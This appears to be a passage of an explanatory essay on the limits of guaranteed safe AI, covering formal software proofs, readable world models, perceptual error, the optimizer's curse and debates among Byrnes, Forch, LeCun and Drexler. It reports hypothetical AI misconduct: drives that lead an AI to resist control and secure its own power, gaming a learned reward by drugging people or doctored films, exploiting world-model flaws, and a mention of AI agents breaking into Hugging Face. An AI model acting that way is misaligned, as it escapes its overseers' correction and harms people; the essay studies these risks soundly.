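They have two further replies. The first is that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models are too. This inference seems hasty. A saboteur can know enough to sink a ship without knowing enough to prove that another ship will never sink, and people might be unable to read the AI's own picture of the world. The second reply, which is stronger, is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.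 The Ariane accident shows the value of making an assumption about horizontal speed explicit.

Perceptual error can also enter through the specification. The rule "never push a person" requires a definition of a person that applies to camera images. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one kind of specification that is written in logic but uses neural networks to connect human concepts to physical situations. Even with a flawless proof that it meets such a specification, the robot could push someone whom the network didn't classify as a person.

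Progress on world models has been slower than progress on proofs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and build a simplified symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites methods that measure the error this simplification introduces, but presents the complete agent as a research goal. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, and tries to identify measurements that would connect a model's behaviour to safety in actual use.

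### What people can now prove about software

Much of the scepticism about formal proof used to concern the amount of work it took. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code used by other programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

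The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Anthropic expressed the expected results of these tests as properties of the compiled programs. Claude wrote proofs of those properties, and a program called Rocq checked them. Each proof shows that a test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes, which is more inputs than any amount of testing could cover.

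EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 specified entry points to the libraries. They assume single-threaded programs running on a modelled RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. The libraries may still have other bugs.

In November, Google DeepMind released proofs that the code of Signal, a messaging service, has key security properties, including that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI agents that wrote the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines. People have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves, but the proof checker can verify the rest.

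In software, the objection to guaranteed safe AI applies to those trusted lines. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and the assumptions behind them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Signal figures fit their argument.

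Software is a favourable case for proof because programmers can define a crash exactly in terms of the machine's memory. The delivery robot's makers could now aim to prove that its planning code never crashes and never requests more than a set force, whatever objects perception reports, truly or falsely. They couldn't prove in the same way that the robot never pushes a person, because nobody has exactly defined a person in terms of pixels. Keles draws a related contrast between a car's engine, which has clear standards of correctness, and its seat, which depends on taste and comfort.

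### Reading the whole world model

If a proof is only as good as the world model it relies on, people might do better to inspect the AI's own world model. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that a fully readable world model would be enough for robust alignment, even if the AI's plans and values stayed opaque.

Ruthenis argues that people struggle to give an AI the right goal because the things they care about are abstract and training signals are crude. If developers could find the right concept inside the world model, such as "what the person giving the order means", they could train the AI to aim at it directly. They could also keep only the world model and train a new decision-making part on it, or write one by hand.

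Ruthenis gave two reasons for thinking that world models would be readable. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world makes certain concepts natural to use, so different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. The second is that many parts of an AI need access to the world model, so the model's contents should be stored in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could read everything at once.

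Ruthenis acknowledged that language models at the time didn't seem to work this way. When researchers edited one so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. The model evidently didn't keep its facts about Rome in one place. Ruthenis expected more capable systems to have a unified world model, but thought existing models might already have one that researchers hadn't found.

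Commenters challenged several steps. One argued that an AI could hold many slightly different versions of a concept, and that training would influence which ones existed, so developers couldn't simply pick out the right one afterwards. Another was very optimistic about finding an AI's concepts of objects such as chairs but pessimistic about finding its concepts of human values. A third pointed out that the hypothesis helps only with concepts that are natural, that the AI has learned faithfully and that people can understand. "Dog" probably qualifies, but a concept an AI invents for a new branch of engineering might not.

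Someone also objected that two agents with the same concepts could have very different purposes. The reply was that the plan uses the concepts only to specify a purpose, and doesn't depend on good concepts leading to good purposes. This seems right, but developers would still have to make the AI adopt the specified purpose.

Ruthenis was mainly trying to address wrong goals. For perceptual error, the main gap is that a readable entry can still be false, as when the robot recorded a person as a bag.

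### Trying out a plan inside a false model

A readable world model also lets people simulate a plan before the machine carries it out. In the dim corridor, the robot's makers could simulate a million pushes of objects labelled "bag". The simulation would draw its cases from the world model, which still contains the old miss rate. About 2,100 of the pushes would be of people, giving an estimated risk of 0.21%, with a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points. The true risk is 1.2%, so a plan nearly six times as dangerous as it appears would pass the simulation.

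More simulations would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the truth. As the number of runs $n$ grows,

$$\frac{\text{harmful runs}}{n} \;\to\; P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm}), \quad \text{which can differ from } P_{\text{world}}(\text{harm})$$

If perception had missed the person altogether, no simulated push would involve anyone, and the estimated risk would be zero. A human supervisor watching the simulation would see the robot drive down an empty corridor.

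Simulation can still catch a planner that has a bug or a badly chosen penalty, because those faults produce bad results even in a correct model. To catch a false entry in the model, the check needs information that the planner didn't use. A thermal camera could provide some. Alternatively, the makers could run the simulation again with every bag replaced by a person and allow only pushes that would be harmless in both cases. The robot could then nudge light cartons but would have to go round anything heavier.

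## What each side assumes the system can do

The robot's makers can rerun a simulation with every bag replaced by a person because they know which false entry would be dangerous and because the robot has only three ways to deal with an object. Nobody could list all the false entries that might matter in an AI that ran a company. People who think a partly opaque system can be safe often have something like the robot in mind, while many of their critics are thinking of something more like the AI that runs a company.

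*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a forum post, makes a similar point about the wider dispute between pessimists about AI, who rely mostly on theory, and their critics, who rely on studies of current models. It argues that the two views are more compatible than they seem, because the pessimists are talking about powerful artificial agents that can model the world as people do.

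### Reach and self-correction

The two capacities that matter most here are a system's reach and its ability to notice and correct its own errors. When Byrnes and a commenter, Valentin Forch, argued in early 2026, each had a different combination of the two in mind. The table shows the systems they were thinking of and two others.

| | Weak self-correction | Strong self-correction |
|---|---|---|
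| Small reach | The delivery robot with caps on force and speed. The case for safety is stronger, because the caps hold even if every label is wrong. | Forch's self-driving car, with humanlike perception and a conventional planner. The case for safety is stronger, but a car can kill, so it needs a long test record as well. |
| Large reach | A planner like LeCun's running a chemical plant, with a world model as brittle as current ones. The argument from perceptual error is stronger, because one false reading could cause a disaster. | Byrnes's autonomous agent, which could found and run companies. The argument from perceptual error is weaker, but so is the case for safety, because a wrong goal could do great harm. |

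The placements are rough. A single car has a small reach because it can hurt only people near it, but thousands of cars with the same software have a much larger reach. Forch thought that all vehicles going rogue at once would probably end human civilisation.

Increasing a system's reach is also much easier than improving its self-correction. An owner can connect an existing planner to more valves or bank accounts in an afternoon without changing the system's perception module. A system with a good safety record can therefore become dangerous even though nothing inside it has changed.

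### Would a dangerous system make such mistakes?

Some people reply that the lower left cell is nearly empty. To do great harm, a system would have to carry out long plans in the real world, and such plans fail if the planner's picture of the world is badly wrong. So a system capable enough to be dangerous would perceive things well enough to avoid a mistake like the one in the corridor. Dalrymple and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that accurate world models must be possible.

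The reply is somewhat persuasive against stories in which an AI that mistakes people for bags takes over the world, but it applies only to harm that takes skill. The Ariane software destroyed a rocket without understanding rockets, because engineers had connected it to the nozzles. A chemical plant's controller could cause an explosion by opening one valve at the wrong time.

The reply also treats ability as a single quantity, so a system that is good at planning must also be good at perception. Current models don't fit this assumption well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in front with no steam rising from them. Models from several companies got it wrong, although AI has contributed to computer-checked progress on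 the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to answer all four correctly four times each, the average for these five fell to 86%. Across all 18 models, visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. In 16% of the failures, the mistake involved something partly hidden or overlapping, like the person under the coat.

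The 73% figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and 58% of the questions included an image. An AI model also sorted the errors by cause, though a second model chose the same cause 84% of the time. The comparison with people is more informative. On the questions collected for the test, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and following procedures, whereas the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision.

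Longer reasoning didn't help much with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and procedural questions but by only 3 on vision. A planner that starts from a false label may therefore make a more elaborate plan if it reasons for longer, without correcting the label.

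Noticing an error is a separate ability. When Anthropic's models were wrong, they expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't count doubts about correct answers, so these figures don't show whether a model's doubt is a useful sign of error.

Using a second model as a check may also help less than one would hope, because models, like redundant sensors, can fail from a common cause. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 18 models on intuitive visual reasoning. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of them failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three. On a typical task that at least five models failed, 80% of the failures had the same cause.

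However, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74% for consistency on Kelly and colleagues' vision questions, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%. Perception is clearly improving along with other abilities, though not at the same rate. *HumanSightBench* (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first or joint first in 14 of 21 visual abilities, but behind the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max in others, including colour perception. All these tests also use questions about given images, whereas a robot can move closer and look again.

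### Harm that comes before the correction

A system that eventually corrects every mistake can still act on one before correcting it. The Cruise car, for example, was already dragging the pedestrian when its software detected that something was wrong.

A simple model shows what matters. Suppose a system has a false entry in its world model. It discovers such errors at an average rate of $\mu$ per hour, and while the entry remains, it takes irreversible actions based on it at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. If both happen at random moments, the chance that an irreversible action comes first is

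$$P = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}$$

If the system takes an hour on average to find a false entry, and would act irreversibly on it once in 100 hours, the chance that it acts before finding the error is about 1%. Finding errors ten times as fast lowers that chance to 0.1%. But if a company runs 100,000 copies and each acquires one false entry a day, the copies will still take about 100 irreversible actions based on false entries every day. Many would be as harmless as a misaddressed email, but a wrong money transfer or dose of medicine might do harm.

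Builders can also reduce $\lambda$ by requiring fresh sensor data or a person's approval before any action that can't be undone. This works well if the irreversible actions are easy to list, as they are for the delivery robot. Someone running a company does irreversible things all day, including hiring people, signing contracts and telling customers things they will remember. An AI doing that job would lose much of the speed that made it attractive if it had to ask permission each time.

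### Correcting facts and correcting goals

In a comment under his post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes argued that sensory input corrects people's beliefs better than it corrects their desires. A false belief leads to predictions that fail, but learning to predict the world more accurately does not determine what someone should do in it.

Suppose the delivery robot could learn from experience. After pushing what it took for a bag in dim light, it might detect that the object was a person. After enough such cases, it would raise its estimate of how often it mistakes people for bags in dim light and start going around these objects. In good light, its estimate is already correct. It would keep pushing a few people there, because no camera image can show that its makers set the penalty for pushing a person too low.

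The makers can read the complaints and raise the penalty, but the robot could store the same complaints as facts about what people say and leave its penalties unchanged. A better world model usually helps a system with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively. So even if the reply about clear perception were correct, it would address only one source of danger.

The line between facts and goals isn't perfectly sharp. A commenter under Byrnes's post pointed out that a planner scores only its own internal representation of the world. A rule against pushing people depends on a learned concept of a person, so better perception would improve the rule by improving that concept. The commenter was more worried about concepts such as obedience. A long search might find a plan that scores very highly for obedience even though a system carrying it out would not be obeying anyone.

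Another commenter expected an AI's existing values to influence what it learned, as people's do, and thought it more likely than not that the effects of training in good character would last. Byrnes doubted that they would survive unlimited learning without human input. He expected a system that kept rewriting itself through such learning to lose more and more of what it had learned from people.

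### Byrnes on LeCun's cost module

Byrnes had already applied this worry to LeCun's architecture, whose hard-wired intrinsic cost is supposed to determine how the system behaves. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests that this module might include equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argued that each could give a capable AI a reason to resist control. For example, an AI that "dislikes" a low battery and predicts that people may not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply. He thought leaving out these three drives wouldn't be enough, because an AI that wanted to design a better solar cell would also benefit from staying switched on and gaining resources.

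LeCun also suggested drives that would make the AI sociable, such as a lower cost when it perceives joy in people nearby. His paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In Byrnes's version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to imitate the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the cost module.

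Byrnes gave two examples of how this could fail. The AI could earn excellent ratings by keeping people drugged and grateful. Or it could discover that films of happy people also score well, and then edit the films until the network gave them absurdly high scores. In the second case, the planner would find and exploit the network's perceptual error, because it searches for high scores and the error produces them. The critic, the learned part that estimates future cost, could go wrong in the same way when scoring plans unlike any the system had tried.

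A reader objected that the cost module in LeCun's design receives states from the world model, not raw video. Byrnes thought this might make the network harder to fool but would make rating harder, since people would have to interpret strings of learned numbers. He left open that the problem could be solved, because many people are kind and some mechanism in the brain must produce that kindness. He works on finding that mechanism. But he objected that LeCun treated the problem as a detail to settle later, when it should come before the rest of the project.

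The criticism matters less for a machine that controls the temperature of a tank, because its cost module can take its main input from a thermometer and needs no concept of joy. It is much stronger for the general-purpose assistants that LeCun's paper also discusses, because no simple sensor can measure most of what people want from an assistant.

### Why better planning can magnify errors

A planner can find a flaw in its world model just by comparing many plans. Suppose several plans are equally good, and the world model scores each with a random error that averages zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which tends to be the one the model overestimates most. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose by such estimates should expect the result to be worse than estimated, even if no individual estimate is biased.

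They gave the example of three options that are all worth exactly zero. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking option appears on average to be worth 0.85. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* sets out methods for larger numbers, which give these results:

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the best-looking plan |
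|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The overrating grows slowly. For $n$ plans it is never more than

$$\sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that this bound is very inaccurate for small numbers, but the bound still shows how quickly the growth slows. The delivery robot compares three actions, so it is near the top of the table. A planner that has an equally accurate world model but searches a million action sequences overrates its choice nearly six times as much as the robot does.

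Overrating plans doesn't by itself make the choice worse. If all the plans are equally good, it makes no difference which one the planner picks. If their true values vary too, a wider search usually finds a better plan. For example, if the true values have a standard deviation of 1, like the errors, the best-looking of 1,000 plans is estimated at about 4.6 above average, and its true value is about 2.3 above average. With a million plans, the estimate rises to about 6.9 and the true value to about 3.4, so the planner is more overconfident but has also found a better plan.

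The danger comes when the world model is less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose that 99% of plans are familiar ones with a true value of 0, which the model scores with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The other 1% are unusual and do damage, so their true value is −2. Because the model has little data about them, its errors have a standard deviation of 2. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows how often a harmful plan would get the highest score:

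| Plans compared | Unusual plans among them | Chance that an unusual plan looks best |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 91% |

In this example, making the planner stronger makes the whole system more dangerous, even though the world model hasn't changed and the planner's code is as readable as before. This happens only if the errors in the plans' scores are largely independent, because an error that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change how the plans rank, however many there are.

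Smith and Winkler recommended the standard remedy, which is to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to adjust it further the less reliable it is. They also found that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values become more different, and confirmed this in a correction to their figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007). With the right adjustment, the planner in the example would discount the unusual plans heavily and choose a familiar one.

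To make the adjustment, though, the system has to know how large its errors are for each kind of plan. The delivery robot already used Bayes' rule, but it went wrong in dim light because it had the wrong error rate. A cruder solution is to penalise every unfamiliar plan. Byrnes thought this idea might have some merit, but he warned that the obvious versions would stop an AI from making discoveries. That would hardly matter for a delivery robot, but it would defeat the purpose of an AI scientist.

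The commenter who discussed obedience was more hopeful, arguing that an agent whose plans keep exploiting flaws in its own world model won't get much done in the real world, so developers will have to solve the problem to make their products work. This seems the best argument that capable systems will make fewer such mistakes. But developers will have the strongest incentive to fix the errors that make products fail often and visibly, and a rare failure with terrible consequences may not show up in time.

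### Self-driving cars and human-level agents

In the main text of his post, Byrnes argued that an AI can achieve impressive things in two ways that work in practice. It can imitate people, which is how he thought language models got nearly all their abilities, or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. He thought that only the second could lead to superintelligence, and that it would produce ruthless behaviour unless someone invented a way to prevent it.

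Forch agreed that training a whole system by reward was dangerous but wanted to discuss human-level AI. Forch proposed combining brain-like perception with old-fashioned planning algorithms that people had written and could read. Developers might have to train everything together at first, but they could then discard the part that had learned to act and keep the perception module and its world model. The remaining problem would be making the world model intelligible. To illustrate the value of a world model, Forch described one that could reliably predict a car's surroundings for the next 30 seconds.

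Byrnes replied that a world model without any learning from reward could not do anything very useful. A mathematician who tries a method of proof and fails becomes less likely to try it on similar problems, and Byrnes regarded such learning as essential to acquiring and using any expertise. Byrnes and Forch were partly using words differently, since Forch counted some methods of learning from reward among the old-fashioned algorithms.

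Byrnes also repeated the objection he had made to Mayer in 2024, that the world model would be an enormous unlabeled structure. This time he imagined one with 10 million entries and a billion connections between them, and asked how anyone could tell whether a plan made up of a few thousand entries would kill 200 million people. He estimated that a person consults and edits their own world model perhaps five times a second, and that an AI working at human speed would do the same. At that rate, it would make 288,000 edits in a 16-hour day, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need 4,800 hours to check them.

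In a later reply, Forch said that reviewers wouldn't need to read everything. Only a few high-level entries, far fewer than 100, would be active at any moment, just as a person can imagine only a few things at once. Developers could work out what those entries meant, test the part that chooses actions for signs of ruthlessness, and run the system at full speed once it passed.

This is a reasonable plan for a car, because the manufacturer can freeze the software between releases so that the version on the road is the one that passed. The plan is much less convincing for an agent that keeps learning, because the results apply only to the agent as it was when tested. Byrnes had raised this difficulty earlier in the exchange. If the world model keeps changing, developers have to keep stopping the system to study it again.

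When Byrnes asked for an example that could plausibly cause or prevent human extinction, Forch couldn't offer one that went much beyond self-driving. Byrnes had in mind AIs with the abilities of Jeff Bezos or Stalin. He also thought that anyone who could build one AI as capable as a brilliant human could soon run a million copies that shared their knowledge, so AI would not stay long at the human level that Forch wanted to discuss. Forch accepted that this might be possible and thought people should prevent it.

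Byrnes thought existing language models showed that safety was more or less solved for weaker AI, by which he meant that these models posed a negligible risk of extinction. He wrote this some months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He also believed that the language models of the time could never develop whole new fields of science by themselves. AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem is at most weak evidence against that, because he had set a much higher bar of centuries' worth of progress with no human input.

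### Are narrow services enough?

If human-level agents are much harder to make safe, people might choose not to build them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that they could get most of the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of specialised services. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources and then deliver its result. One might design a component, another test the design and a third look for safety problems. Together they could do almost anything, including developing new services, without a single agent with long-term goals of its own.

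Drexler's proposal would keep most systems in the top row of the table. A chess service outputs only chess moves, so it can do very little damage however opaque its network is. The boundaries also help testers know what to look for, because failures are much easier to define for a service that translates leases than for one that runs a property company.

A collection of services can do more than any one of them, however. If one service misreads a medical scan, a second may calculate a dose from its output and a third may order the drug, even though each of these two could be doing its own job perfectly. The programming teams that missed sepsis cases divided their work in a similar way, and they did better when one agent was responsible for the safety of the finished program. But an agent with that much authority over the others starts to resemble the general system that the design was meant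 to avoid, especially if it can also modify them or create new ones.

Byrnes's objection is about competition. He expects an enormous market for AIs that can work things out on their own in situations unlike any people have dealt with before. He estimates that 100 AIs as good at business as Bezos, who made $250 billion, could in principle earn $25 trillion over 20 years. He argues that a firm that kept pausing its system to inspect it would lose to a rival that ran 100,000 copies at full speed. Shah had made a milder version of this argument when he predicted that developers who built one module at a time would fall behind.

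Competition sometimes favours narrow systems. A chess program that runs on a phone beats every human player, and a general AI would do well to use it to win a game. Specialised services should remain competitive wherever a task has clear boundaries and a clear measure of success. The largest profits in Byrnes's example come from tasks that have neither, such as founding a company.

Forch answered that governments could agree to ban research on superintelligence, and that people would still get most of what they wanted from AI at or below the human level. Forch also doubted that a business could profit from agents with poor perception, since it would have to put up with the damage they did. Another commenter expected customers to refuse unsafe products. These pressures do affect companies, as when Waymo lost access to California's freeways, but they work best when people can see the harm early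 enough to respond.

The objection from competition is that some firms will build something other than narrow services. This doesn't show that narrow services are unsafe. A government deciding what to permit has to consider the prediction, although the owner of an office building can reasonably ignore it when deciding whether to buy a delivery robot.
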